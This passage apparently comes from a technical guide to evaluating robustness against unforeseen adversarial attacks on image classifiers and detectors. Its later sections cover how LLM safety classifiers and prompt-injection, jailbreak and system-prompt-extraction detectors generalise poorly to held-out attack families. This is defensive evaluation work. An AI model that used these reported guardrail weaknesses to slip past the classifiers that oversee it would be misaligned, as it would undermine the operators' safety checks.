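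Differences and ratios are less certain than the accuracies they come from. The excess loss at the start of this section combined four accuracies: 50%, 32%, 52% and 40%. If each came from a separate sample of 1,000 images, the 95% margin on the 6-point result would be about 6 points, so the true value could be zero. With 10,000 images per sample, the margin would be about 2 points. Ratios are least certain when the reference accuracy is low. A reference accuracy of 3% on 1,000 images has a 95% interval of roughly 2.0% to 4.3%, so a model with 2% accuracy could have a ratio from 47 to 98, before counting the uncertainty in its own accuracy.

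Testing all the models on the same images usually narrows the margin on the difference between them, because an image that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. If two models each get about half of 1,000 images right, the margin would be about 4.4 points on separate samples, but about 2 points if they saw the same images and disagreed on only 100 of them. For more complicated scores such as UAR or CR, the evaluator can draw images at random from the test set, with repeats, and recompute the score using the same draw for the models and references. The spread of the scores over a few thousand draws gives the margin.

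These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. They don't account for an attack missing perturbations that would fool the model, or for variation between training runs of the same method. The evaluator can roughly estimate the variation between runs by testing several independently trained copies of a model, and should report it separately.

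## Explaining a drop and reducing it by training

Adversarial training on a set Δ often protects against slightly larger Lp noise, but small warps still easily cause errors. This difference has several explanations, which call for different remedies. They are worth considering only after the evaluator has ruled out a weak original attack, including one that failed to reveal catastrophic overfitting.

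### Conflicts between norms

A model may do badly on a neighbouring set because resisting it requires the opposite of what resisting Δ requires. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this happens for one simple kind of data with L∞ and L1 perturbations. (The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.) The data have two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 features:

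- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise;
- x₁ to x_d are independent normal random numbers with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

So x₀ is a strong clue to the class, while each other feature is a very weak one. If d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, then η = 0.02. Classifier A uses only x₀ and is right 95% of the time. Classifier B adds up the 10,000 weak features. For class +1, the sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so B is right 97.7% of the time.

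An L∞ budget of 2η = 0.04 is too small to change the sign of x₀, so A is unaffected. But lowering every weak feature by 0.04 moves the mean of the sum from 200 to −200, and B's accuracy falls to 2.3%. An L1 budget of 2 is enough to flip x₀, so A's accuracy falls to zero, but it can move the sum by only 2, so B's accuracy is still 97.6%.

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. If the L∞ attack changes an input of class +1, x₀ still points to +1 but the weak features now look like class −1. If the L1 attack flips x₀ in an input of class −1, the result has the same distribution, but the correct answer is the opposite. Any classifier's accuracies under these two perturbations therefore add up to 100%, so its average robust accuracy over the two sets can't exceed 50%, which is what always answering +1 achieves.

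Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts, which can hide x₀ among the weak features. Both proofs assume that the features are independent within each class and that the budgets are large enough to disguise one group of features. The first proof extends to other dual norms (pairs with 1/p + 1/q = 1) but not to L∞ and L2, the pair that evaluators test most often. Tramèr and Boneh point out that real data are far more complicated, so the proofs don't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

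On photographs, they found a much milder conflict. They trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 against L∞ perturbations of 4/255, L1 perturbations of 7.84, or both.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L1 | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worse attack for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

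The L∞ model's accuracy is about 55 points lower under L1 attacks than under L∞ attacks. Training on the worse of the two attacks recovers 46 of those points but lowers L∞ accuracy by about 5 points. Most of the drop therefore comes from never having trained on L1 perturbations, and at most a few points come from a conflict between L1 and L∞ robustness. Both jointly trained models also reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so memorisation may explain part of the remaining loss.

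The conflict may be stronger between Lp noise and colour changes. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) argues that resisting Lp noise requires a small loss gradient, while resisting colour changes requires a gradient perpendicular to the directions in which colours change. Suppose that telling two classes apart requires a gradient g with g · u ≥ 25, where u = (3, 4). The shortest such gradient is (3, 4), with length 5. If colour changes act along the first axis, the first component must be zero, and the shortest gradient is then (0, 6.25). Making the model ignore colour therefore makes it 25% more sensitive to L2 noise. The argument assumes that the colour direction partly overlaps with u, and it holds only for perturbations small enough that the loss is nearly linear.

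In tests on CIFAR-100, a joint training method called RAMP had 25.5% accuracy under an L∞ attack, as good as training on L∞ alone, but only 2.9% under a colour attack. Another method, MNG, had 4.7% under the L∞ attack and 30.3% under the colour attack. A conflict between the two kinds of robustness would produce this pattern. But RAMP was designed for several Lp norms, so its low colour score may reflect its design rather than a conflict.

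### How far the features move

A second explanation does not need a conflict. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, relate the loss on a new attack to how far perturbations move the model's internal features. They split the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns those numbers into scores. If N(x) holds the permitted versions of image x, the variation of h is

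V(h, N) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Variation is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images. For example, if the only feature is 3a − b, where a and b are pixel values, and the L∞ budget is 0.1, the feature can rise or fall by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so its variation is 0.8.

Let Δ′ be a larger set that contains Δ, and let "loss" mean the average worst-case loss over a set. The bound is

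loss(Δ′) − loss(Δ) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, Δ′)

where ρ limits how quickly the loss changes with the scores, and σ how quickly the scores change with the features. A developer who doesn't know Δ′ can't compute V(h, Δ′). The paper therefore introduces an expansion function s, which gives the largest variation on Δ′ that is possible for a given variation on Δ:

loss(Δ′) − loss(Δ) ≤ ρ · σ · s(V(h, Δ))

In the two-pixel example, doubling the budget doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v. The bound is small if the features barely change within the trained set and the new set doesn't extend far beyond it.

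Sometimes no expansion function exists. If a developer trains only on clean images, Δ contains only the original image, so every model has zero variation on Δ, even though its features could move any distance under attack. For linear features and Lp balls, the paper proves that an expansion function exists, provided the features don't respond vastly more to some directions than to others. For neural networks, the evidence is measurements on 315 ResNet-18 checkpoints for each training norm. Variation on the larger set always stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. But the larger sets were all built from L∞ and L2 balls, so the measurements don't show whether low variation under L∞ noise limits variation under warps.

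Even where s exists, the bound is often too loose to help. Suppose ρσ = 1, the variation on Δ is 3 and s(v) = 2v. The bound then lets the loss rise by up to 6. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 90% under the trained attack, its loss is 0.11. It could therefore rise to 6.11, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2%, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure. The bound also counts features that move towards the correct class as much as features that move away from it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it may predict unforeseen loss poorly. Their 2025 version, described earlier, no longer requires Δ′ to contain Δ, so it can compare an L∞ ball with an L2 ball, but it is loose for similar reasons.

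Low variation is not enough on its own, because a model that gives every image the same features has no variation but can't classify anything.

### Coarse and fine patterns

A third explanation is that training on fine perturbations could leave a model vulnerable to coarse ones. Coarse patterns, such as fog or overall contrast, change slowly across a picture and have low spatial frequency, while fine detail has high spatial frequency. Random noise contains much more fine detail than fog does.

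The main evidence is in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both made models much more robust to high-frequency perturbations but less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. Both methods improved accuracy on noise and many kinds of blur but reduced it on fog and contrast. This fits the low fog scores that Croce and colleagues found for L∞-trained models.

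*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) later found the same shift inside the models, where the share of low-frequency information in the first layer's output rose during adversarial training. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that the low and middle frequencies of adversarial images cause the errors in adversarially trained models, while the middle and high frequencies cause them in ordinary models. This difference may be partly an effect of the attacks. According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), attacks with access to the model adapt to whichever frequencies it is sensitive to.

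Experiments that change only the training frequencies are more direct. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes models trained on adversarial perturbations from one of four frequency bands. Each model did well against attacks in its own band. Models trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted a fairly broad range of other attacks, more so than models trained on low frequencies. Random perturbations seem to work less well at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) cites an experiment in which randomly perturbing low frequencies during training did not improve low-frequency robustness and lowered accuracy on foggy images.

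But frequency can't explain all the losses. In Dai and colleagues' 2025 results, the L∞-trained model did far better under ReColor than under StAdv. If frequency were the whole explanation, the model should have done better under StAdv, because StAdv's small warps mainly alter edges, which are fine detail, while ReColor's colour changes are mostly coarse.

Making a model rely on coarse (low-frequency) patterns doesn't make it very robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), models with a strong low-frequency bias became only modestly more robust, even though their frequency reliance shifted much more than that of the "neurally guided" models they were compared with. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that low-frequency and high-frequency attacks at 8/255 were both highly effective against vision-language models, so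 weakness in a single frequency band can't explain those failures.

### Finding the cause in a particular model

The evaluator can check whether robustness to Δ conflicts with robustness to the new attack by training the same architecture on both together and on each separately. If the joint model's accuracy on each attack is within a few points of the model trained on that attack alone, the original model mainly lacked training on the new attack. A conflict is more likely if every gain in accuracy on one attack comes with a similar drop on the other, however the two are weighted in training. These drops should also appear on the training images, because a drop that appears only on test images could come from memorisation.

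To test the variation account, the evaluator can measure how far each attack moves each image's features. If the account is right, the new attack should move them farther than the attack used in training, and the model should fail mostly on the images whose features move farthest. If the features move no farther but accuracy still drops, the direction of the movement matters more than its size, and training for lower variation may not help. The evaluator can also compare models with similar standard scores, because the ones with lower variation should lose less accuracy.

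Frequency is the easiest explanation to test. The evaluator runs PGD with a filter that keeps the perturbation within one band after each step, using the same budget for every band. If frequency explains the drop, failures should concentrate in bands that were weak or absent in the trained perturbations. Removing such a band from the new perturbation, and scaling the rest back up to the original size, should also restore much of the accuracy. An ordinary model is a useful control because some bands may be harder for every model.

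More than one explanation can be correct. If a model is weak against coarse patterns, its features will probably also move a lot under fog. The frequency result is then more useful to the developer because it shows which perturbations to add to training.

### Variation and perceptual training

Variation regularisation adds the variation on the trained set to the training loss, multiplied by a weight λ:

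average over x of [ max over x′ ∈ Δ(x) of L(x′, y) + λ · max over x′, x″ ∈ Δ(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted versions of x. In the 2022 paper, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 in L∞ had 12.59% accuracy on a combined test, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all five attacks. Ordinary adversarial training had 2.48%. Accuracy under the trained attack rose slightly, from 47.47% to 48.84%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.83% to 72.91%, about as many points as accuracy on the combined test rose. The tradeoff was better on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell 2.6 points and accuracy on the combined test rose 6.1 points.

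Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) instead changes which perturbations the model is trained on, using those within a limit on LPIPS, a perceptual distance. Li and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with the six new attacks from OODRobustBench.

| Training | Architecture | Clean | Standard L∞ attack | Two new Lp attacks | Four other attacks | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
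| Ordinary adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% | 27.9% |
| Same, with variation regularisation | ResNet-18 | 72.9% | 48.9% | 43.3% | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PAT | ResNet-50 | 71.6% | 28.6% | 33.1% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| PAT with variation regularisation | ResNet-50 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% | 47.8% |
| Four attacks, average loss | ResNet-50 | 86.8% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
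| Four attacks, worst loss | ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 25.6% | 29.8% | 30.2% | 30.0% |

PAT with variation regularisation averages 47.8% on the new attacks, compared with 27.9% for ordinary adversarial training. On the standard attack, it scores 29.4%, while ordinary adversarial training scores 49.4%. It also does 12 points worse on the two new Lp attacks, so its whole advantage comes from the other four. Two of those, PPGD and LPA, are perceptual attacks like the ones it trained on. Its advantage extends beyond these two, as the 2022 paper gives 61.8% under StAdv and 70.7% under ReColor for what appears to be the same model.

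The ordinary model is a ResNet-18 and the PAT models are ResNet-50s, so architecture could explain some of the difference. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) provide a fairer comparison in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 with each method on CIFAR-10 and adjusted the budgets so that most models had similar clean accuracy. The last column averages seven distortions that none of the methods in the table used in training, including Gaussian noise and blur.

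| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | StAdv | Elastic | Mean of seven unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 80.0% | 53.4% | 16.2% | 34.3% | 40.8% |
| L2 | 78.6% | 45.6% | 19.7% | 26.7% | 47.7% |
| PAT | 80.3% | 43.2% | 45.3% | 34.0% | 49.4% |
| Penalty on perturbation size | 80.4% | 48.1% | 41.6% | 36.8% | 55.4% |

With the same architecture, PAT still gains about nine points on unseen attacks and loses ten on the standard attack. Its large gain on StAdv doesn't extend to Elastic, although both attacks warp the image. A developer who wants protection against warps therefore needs to test on more than one warping attack.

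The last row is Azizmalayeri and Rohban's own method. It has no fixed budget, and its training attack maximises the loss minus λ‖δ‖₂. Images that the model classifies confidently get larger perturbations, and images it already misclassifies get almost none. The method uses five attack steps, while ordinary adversarial training often uses ten, so it also takes less compute. Azizmalayeri and Rohban argue that it works because the worst-case loss rises less steeply as the budget grows. They measured a slope of 0.38 for this method, 0.63 for L∞ training and 0.76 for PAT. But PAT does much better than L∞ training on unseen attacks despite its steeper slope, so the slope can't be the full explanation. The L∞ and L2 scores may be somewhat too high because they come from 40-step PGD instead of AutoAttack.

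### Training on several attacks

A developer who knows which attacks to expect can train on all of them, but the gain may be small. Models trained on L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor together (the last two rows of Li and colleagues' table) average about 30% on the six new attacks. That is only slightly more than ordinary L∞ training, even though StAdv and ReColor are among the six. Picking one attack at random for each training step did worse, at 18.8%.

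If training applies every attack to every image, the computation needed to generate perturbations grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Joint training can also cause gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST digits against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks at once, and the better network classified only 52.4% of images correctly under all of the attacks. The networks had learned to ignore small pixel values, so the L1 and L2 attacks had no useful gradients during training. A network trained on L∞ alone had the same flaw. Its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD in L2 but 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients.

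An attacker can also combine perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 model trained on L∞ noise and small rotations kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to use only one of the two on each image. When the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, accuracy fell to 56.0%.

TaFD, Xie and colleagues' method, tries to avoid the conflict by using different parts of the network for different attacks. It groups known attacks by their frequency patterns, predicts which group an input belongs to and sends the input through filters trained for that group. On CIFAR-100 it scores 37.4% under the colour attack and 13.6% under the L∞ attack. These scores are more balanced than RAMP's or MNG's, but the L∞ score is just over half of what L∞ training alone achieves. Because the groups are based on known attacks, inputs from an unforeseen attack could be sent through the wrong filters.

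### Larger models and more data

Larger models and extra data are the usual ways to raise a standard score, but they help less against new attacks. In OODRobustBench, one CIFAR-10 training method scores 67.3% on the standard L∞ attack with a WideResNet-28-10 and 70.7% with the much larger WideResNet-70-16, but its average under the six new attacks rises only from 35.2% to 35.8%. In a separate comparison of model sizes, Li and colleagues also found that larger models scored much lower on new attacks than the trend across models predicted. The difference is less consistent on ImageNet, where moving from the base to the large ConvNeXt in one pair of models raises the standard score by 2.7 points and the new-attack average by 3.1.

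Gains from extra data carry over better to new attacks. For one L2-trained WideResNet-70-16, extra data raises the standard score by 6.1 points and the average under new attacks by 4.7. The type of data can also matter. With another method and the same architecture, a model trained with extra real images scores 1.9 points higher under the standard attack than one trained with generated images, but 2.9 points lower under new attacks.

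Changes to the training objective have sometimes helped more than scale. MMA, which is designed to increase each training image's distance from the decision boundary, scores 10.7 points above the trend for L∞ models. But an L2-trained MMA model in the same benchmark averages 16.5% under new attacks, slightly less than a model with ordinary L2 training, so a method's advantage in one norm may not hold in another.

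### Updating a model when new attacks appear

Since no training method covers every attack, Dai and Xiang (2024) argue in *Position* that a defence should include a quick way to adapt the model to new ones. Dai and colleagues developed such a method in 2025. A developer first trains the model against one known attack, then fine-tunes it briefly whenever another appears. Fine-tuning on a new attack can undo the protection against old ones. To limit this, the method penalises the largest distance an attack can move the model's logits from those for the original image.

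The paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment first trained a model on L2 perturbations, then introduced the StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks one at a time. The table shows the results when each update used only the newest attack.

| Latest training | L2, no penalty | L2, with penalty | StAdv, no penalty | StAdv, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 62.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
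| L∞ | 70.5% | 69.2% | 11.2% | 47.3% |
| ReColor | 66.5% | 61.6% | 3.9% | 25.8% |

Without the penalty, the model lost nearly all its robustness to StAdv by the last update. The penalty slowed this decline but did not prevent it. Continuing to train on old attacks alongside new ones worked much better. With both the penalty and the old attacks, the final model had 58.5% accuracy under StAdv and classified 34.9% of images correctly under all four attacks. Its accuracy under L∞ attacks was 36.4%, compared with 51.4% for the model trained on L∞ alone.

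Training that model took 26.9 hours in total. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks took 61.1 hours and gave a slightly better result, with 37.4% of images classified correctly under all four. Training from scratch on a random attack for each batch took only 13.2 hours and reached 30.8%. Updating saves the most time for a developer who already has a trained model, because each update took about three hours.

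Another penalty takes less compute because it uses random noise instead of an attack. Adding it to the initial L∞ training raised accuracy under StAdv from 6.3% to 42.3%, but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points and L∞ accuracy by 10.4. Across 12 attacks, average accuracy rose by only 3 points, and the model classified only 8.4% of images correctly under all 12. When Dai and colleagues used the noise penalty during fine-tuning instead, it often reduced the share of images classified correctly under both the old and the new attack.

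Updating a model doesn't always work better than training from scratch on all the known attacks, which gave more robust models on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is better in general.

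## Keeping the test unseen and reporting it

Once a developer fine-tunes a model on small warps, a warp test that used to measure robustness to unforeseen perturbations measures in-distribution robustness instead, even though its software and images haven't changed.

A test can lose its value even if no one trains on it. If a developer tries 20 versions of a defence and keeps the one with the highest average score on eight unforeseen attacks, that version wins partly because it happens to suit those eight, even though no version was trained on them. The developer would need new attacks to detect this, because the same eight would favour the same version again even on new photographs.

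Research groups tend to publish and copy the augmentation methods that score well on ImageNet-C, and Mintun and colleagues found that these methods often resemble its corruptions. Over several rounds, the field's augmentations can therefore drift towards the benchmark even if nobody copies a corruption. Test images and code posted online can also end up in web-scraped training sets.

### Splitting the transformations

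Researchers split images into training, validation and test groups so that they don't tune a model on the images they will test it on. They can split transformations the same way, training on the first group, choosing settings with the second, and running the third only once, at the end.

A random split doesn't work well because it often puts close relatives of the test transformations in training. Suppose there are twelve transformations: three warps, three kinds of noise, three colour changes and three weather effects. If six are randomly assigned to training, three to validation and three to the test, each test transformation has an 82% chance of having at least one of its two close relatives in training. The evaluator should therefore assign whole groups, for example noise and colour to training, weather to validation and warps to the test. The minimal sample distance can help form the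 groups. The photographs should also differ between the groups.

However, this split only measures performance on warps. The same method might score much better or much worse if weather were in the test group. The usual solution is to hold out each group in turn.

### Leave-one-family-out testing

This procedure is common for attack detectors, which decide whether an input is an attack instead of classifying what it contains. Their two basic scores are recall, the share of attacks they catch, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless (benign) inputs they flag. For K families of attack D₁ to D_K, the score on family i is

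score_i = Metric( f trained on every family except D_i, tested on D_i )

In practice it takes seven steps.

1. Group the attacks into families before seeing any results, and write down the rule for grouping them.

2. Hold out one family. Remove it from the training data, the tuning data and any examples in the detector's instructions. Thresholds count as well. In *Escalate or Close* (2026), a test of detectors for attacks on websites, training, recalibration and every threshold use only benign traffic and the other families.

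3. Hold out benign inputs from the same source, or only half of the test will be new. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) removes benign sessions from the computers that supplied the held-out attacks.

4. Divide what remains into training and validation data, keeping near-copies together.

5. Train the detector from scratch, set its alarm threshold on the validation data, for example at 1% false positives, and freeze it.

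6. Test once on the held-out family and on benign inputs the detector hasn't seen. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with several random seeds.

7. Put the family back and hold out the next one. Publish the result for each family beside the score from an ordinary random split.

Results can vary widely with the random seed. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on computer networks, one neural network caught 88.2% of an unseen attack family called Botnet in one run and 0.0% in each of the other four, so its average of 17.6% is not close to the result of any run.

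Long training times are one reason to expect the procedure to be less common for robust image classifiers. Dai and colleagues needed 61 hours to train one model on the worst of four attacks. Training four models on three attacks each would take roughly 180 hours, not counting repeats.

### Recent results from attack detectors

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an image detector from 51 statistics, such as edge density and the share of fine detail. They trained it on one of four attacks and tested it on the others. Accuracy was at least 97.8% on the attack used in training and between 86.17% and 99.6% on the rest.

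The lowest figure is for a detector trained on C&W, an attack that looks for small perturbations, and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a random attack a higher score than a random clean input, was still 99.19%. So it ranked the images almost perfectly, and most of its errors came from an alarm threshold that suited C&W but not DAmageNet. A study that reported only AUC would not have shown this threshold problem.

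Some attacks that count as unseen in these studies are very similar to the ones used in training. For example, FGSM and PGD at the same budget differ mainly in how they search for a perturbation. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD and reports strong results on four other attacks. But one of the four is AutoAttack, which contains two versions of PGD, and another is MI-FGSM, which repeats FGSM with momentum.

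Testing a detector on many attacks measures generalisation only if, for each attack, the detector was trained without it. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, report more than 95% accuracy on 12 of 13 attacks and 85.7% on Gaussian blur, which is useful evidence of breadth. *NeuroTrace* (2026) distinguishes breadth from generalisation. Its main detector trains on a mixture of attacks, and the paper calls the result "multi-attack robustness". A separate experiment trains on attacks that have full access to the model and tests on attacks that don't, then does the reverse.

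Stricter tests of detectors outside image recognition have given weaker results. In the network study, average recall on six held-out families at a 1% false positive rate was 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for another tree-based method and about 24% for two neural networks. Adding a rule that flags unfamiliar traffic raised the second tree-based method's recall to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's to 67.0%.

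*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tunes a detector's threshold on some families of adversarial prompt and tests it on another. At the standard setting, the detector's average F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.45 and 0.49. A simpler baseline scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher, but its window length was chosen using the held-out results, which gave it an advantage. The paper's main table of held-out results uses a more sensitive setting, where the new detector looks better.

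### What does 99.98% recall show?

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the best result of this kind in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Their system, AdvGuard, detects attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions by linking each query to the most similar earlier one and classifying the resulting graph. When they held out each of four attack families in turn, recall was 100% on three and 99.90% on the fourth, a mean of 99.98%, with no false positives. Each test had about 1,000 attack graphs, so the classifier missed about one in 4,000.

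The families may differ much less in these graphs than in their wording. The graph classifier receives only the similarity scores and the pattern of links, and all four families produce chains of related queries. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues tested the system's stages on three sets of conversations. A statistical filter that looks for unusually large groups of similar queries, and isn't trained on examples of attacks, reached 100% recall before the trained classifier was applied. On one set, the classifier then cut false positives from 6.70% to 3.18%. The high recall therefore may not have come from anything the classifier learned about the other families.

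Recall was between 91.14% and 100% in the paper's main test, which didn't hold out families. A detector shouldn't do better on families left out of its training, so the main and held-out tests probably differ in difficulty. The main test mixed attack queries into a larger benign stream, while the held-out test used equal numbers of attack and benign graphs.

The result shows that the four families share a pattern the classifier can recognise, which is useful if future attacks share it too. But it is weak evidence about attacks in general, because the effective sample size is four families, not 4,000 graphs. Even if the four were chosen at random, a detector that handles only half of all families would pass all four tests about 6% of the time.

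An evaluator can check for resemblance in several ways:

- Train on one family alone and test on each of the others. If one family is enough to detect the rest, merge them and hold them out together.
- Run a baseline that has learned from no attacks. If it does nearly as well, the held-out score says little about learning.
- Train a classifier to name the family an input came from. If it can't, the families are practically the same in the features the detector uses. If it can, they differ in some way, though perhaps only in formatting.

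### Safety classifiers for language models

Companies put safety classifiers in front of language models to flag harmful requests and attempts to override the model's instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and test data, AUC was 0.996 to 0.999 across four language models. It fell to 0.829 to 0.920 when Fomin held out whole datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, which means the classifier ranked the benign prompt above the malicious one in 8.8% of benign-malicious pairs instead of 0.4%.

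The gap arises partly because a classifier can learn where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising the source is enough to label those prompts correctly. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on datasets that mix the two, so single-class datasets can't account for the whole gap. The classifier also flagged 17.4% of a collection of benign office emails when that collection was held out of training. Seven standard methods for improving generalisation changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

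Results on individual datasets were erratic. The Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out set of attacks on AI agents, while the one based on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of them. Fomin also tested deployed classifiers, including LlamaGuard, which caught 97.4% of harmful requests, which it is designed to detect, but only 27.4% of malicious instructions placed in outside material such as emails.

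*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new, private ones. The most accurate classifier overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the private ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

These drops come partly from the mix of prompts. The private set has 135 harmful prompts and only 10 benign ones, while the public set has 800 harmful and 500 benign. A classifier that lets almost everything through gets the benign prompts right, so it scores much higher on the public set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. The last two columns below correct for this using Young's published totals. They are ranges because the totals don't show how many of the ten benign private prompts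 each classifier got right.

| Classifier | All prompts, public | All prompts, private | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard's apparent drop of 26 points disappears, since it catches about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain very large. They may reflect training on the public prompts, but the private prompts were also meant to be difficult, and Young acknowledges that the comparison can't prove contamination. Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how well they generalise. A small gap between the two sets isn't enough, though, since Granite-Guardian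 misses about half the harmful prompts in both and gets a third of the benign ones wrong.

Some kinds of novelty do less damage. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removes four of 16 risk topics from the training data, and results on three of them stay comparable to those with full training. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a public competition, a multilingual classifier scored 0.834 on validation data similar to its training data but 0.448 on the competition's test. A new topic in a familiar kind of prompt seems to be easier to handle than a new source, where the topic, format and type of attack can all change.

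### Where the comparison with images breaks down

The procedures carry over from images to text quite well. Evaluators can still hold out families, freeze thresholds and report each family separately. Undisclosed training data is a problem for text too. *Escalate or Close* points out that holding out a family doesn't make it new to a language model whose pretraining data may have included it.

Perturbation size doesn't carry over to text, which has no agreed equivalent of ε. Adding "not" to "the patient is allergic to penicillin" inserts only four characters, including a space, but reverses the meaning. Translating the sentence into French changes most of the characters and keeps the meaning. By edit count, the first change is small and the second is large, although only the second preserves the correct label. Distances between a neural network's representations of two texts handle translation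 better but have the same weaknesses as perceptual distances between images.

Without a perturbation budget, ε, an evaluator can't use a norm to check whether a perturbation is within the limit, and so can't tell a missed attack from an untested perturbation. The evaluator also can't plot accuracy against ε or raise ε until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy drops from 90% to 30% on new prompts, the change in the prompts could be slight or drastic.

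Evaluators can describe the kind of change. *UniGuard* (2026) distinguishes a new type of input, such as a record of an agent's actions instead of a single prompt, from a familiar type in a new format. It also considers new policies, which set different rules for what to block. These categories are helpful, but a new policy can change the correct answer, in which case it isn't a perturbation in the sense used for images.

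### Public or private, fixed or newly searched

Anyone can rerun a public test, find its mistakes and compare models on it. A private test is harder to train on, but outsiders have to trust its labels and composition. Correcting Young's figures was possible only because the paper gives the numbers of harmful and benign prompts. Organisers of private tests should publish at least those numbers, along with the rule for choosing items. A private test also gradually becomes less private, because every score a developer receives reveals a little about it. Organisers can slow this by limiting submissions.

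Organisers of adversarial image tests would have to keep the distortion programs private until they replace them, and then publish the old ones. Keeping the photographs private isn't enough, because the attack computes a new perturbation for every model. The organisers should also run a few old models on both the old and the new test, so that readers can tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse model.

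Another way to renew a test is by date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests a detector on each week's prompts after training it on earlier weeks, so the test can't have been in the training data. A detector trained only on the first month caught 98.0% of attacks, and one retrained every week caught 99.8%. The margin of error on the lower figure is 2 points, so the gain from retraining is uncertain.

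Evaluators also have to choose between a fixed suite of attacks and a new search against each model. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists the reliability of fixed suites as a contradiction in the literature, with AutoAttack and RobustBench on one side and Dai and colleagues' work on the other. The two sides mostly address different questions. AutoAttack and RobustBench concern robustness within a single Lp ball, while Dai and colleagues' work concerns robustness to many kinds of attack. Talluri also reports a 23.5-point difference between average and worst-case robustness for leading models.

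A fixed suite is better for ranking models because each one faces the same procedure, but it is too lenient to support claims about attackers, who can adapt. When Kaul and colleagues aimed attacks at their own detector, its detection rate was between 84% and 90%, compared with accuracy above 95% on most of the fixed list. Leave-one-family-out testing has the same limit, and Fomin warns that a small gap between known and held-out datasets does not guarantee robustness against an adaptive attacker. An evaluator with time for both a fixed suite and a new search for attacks should report the results separately and state how much computation the search used.

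### A reporting template

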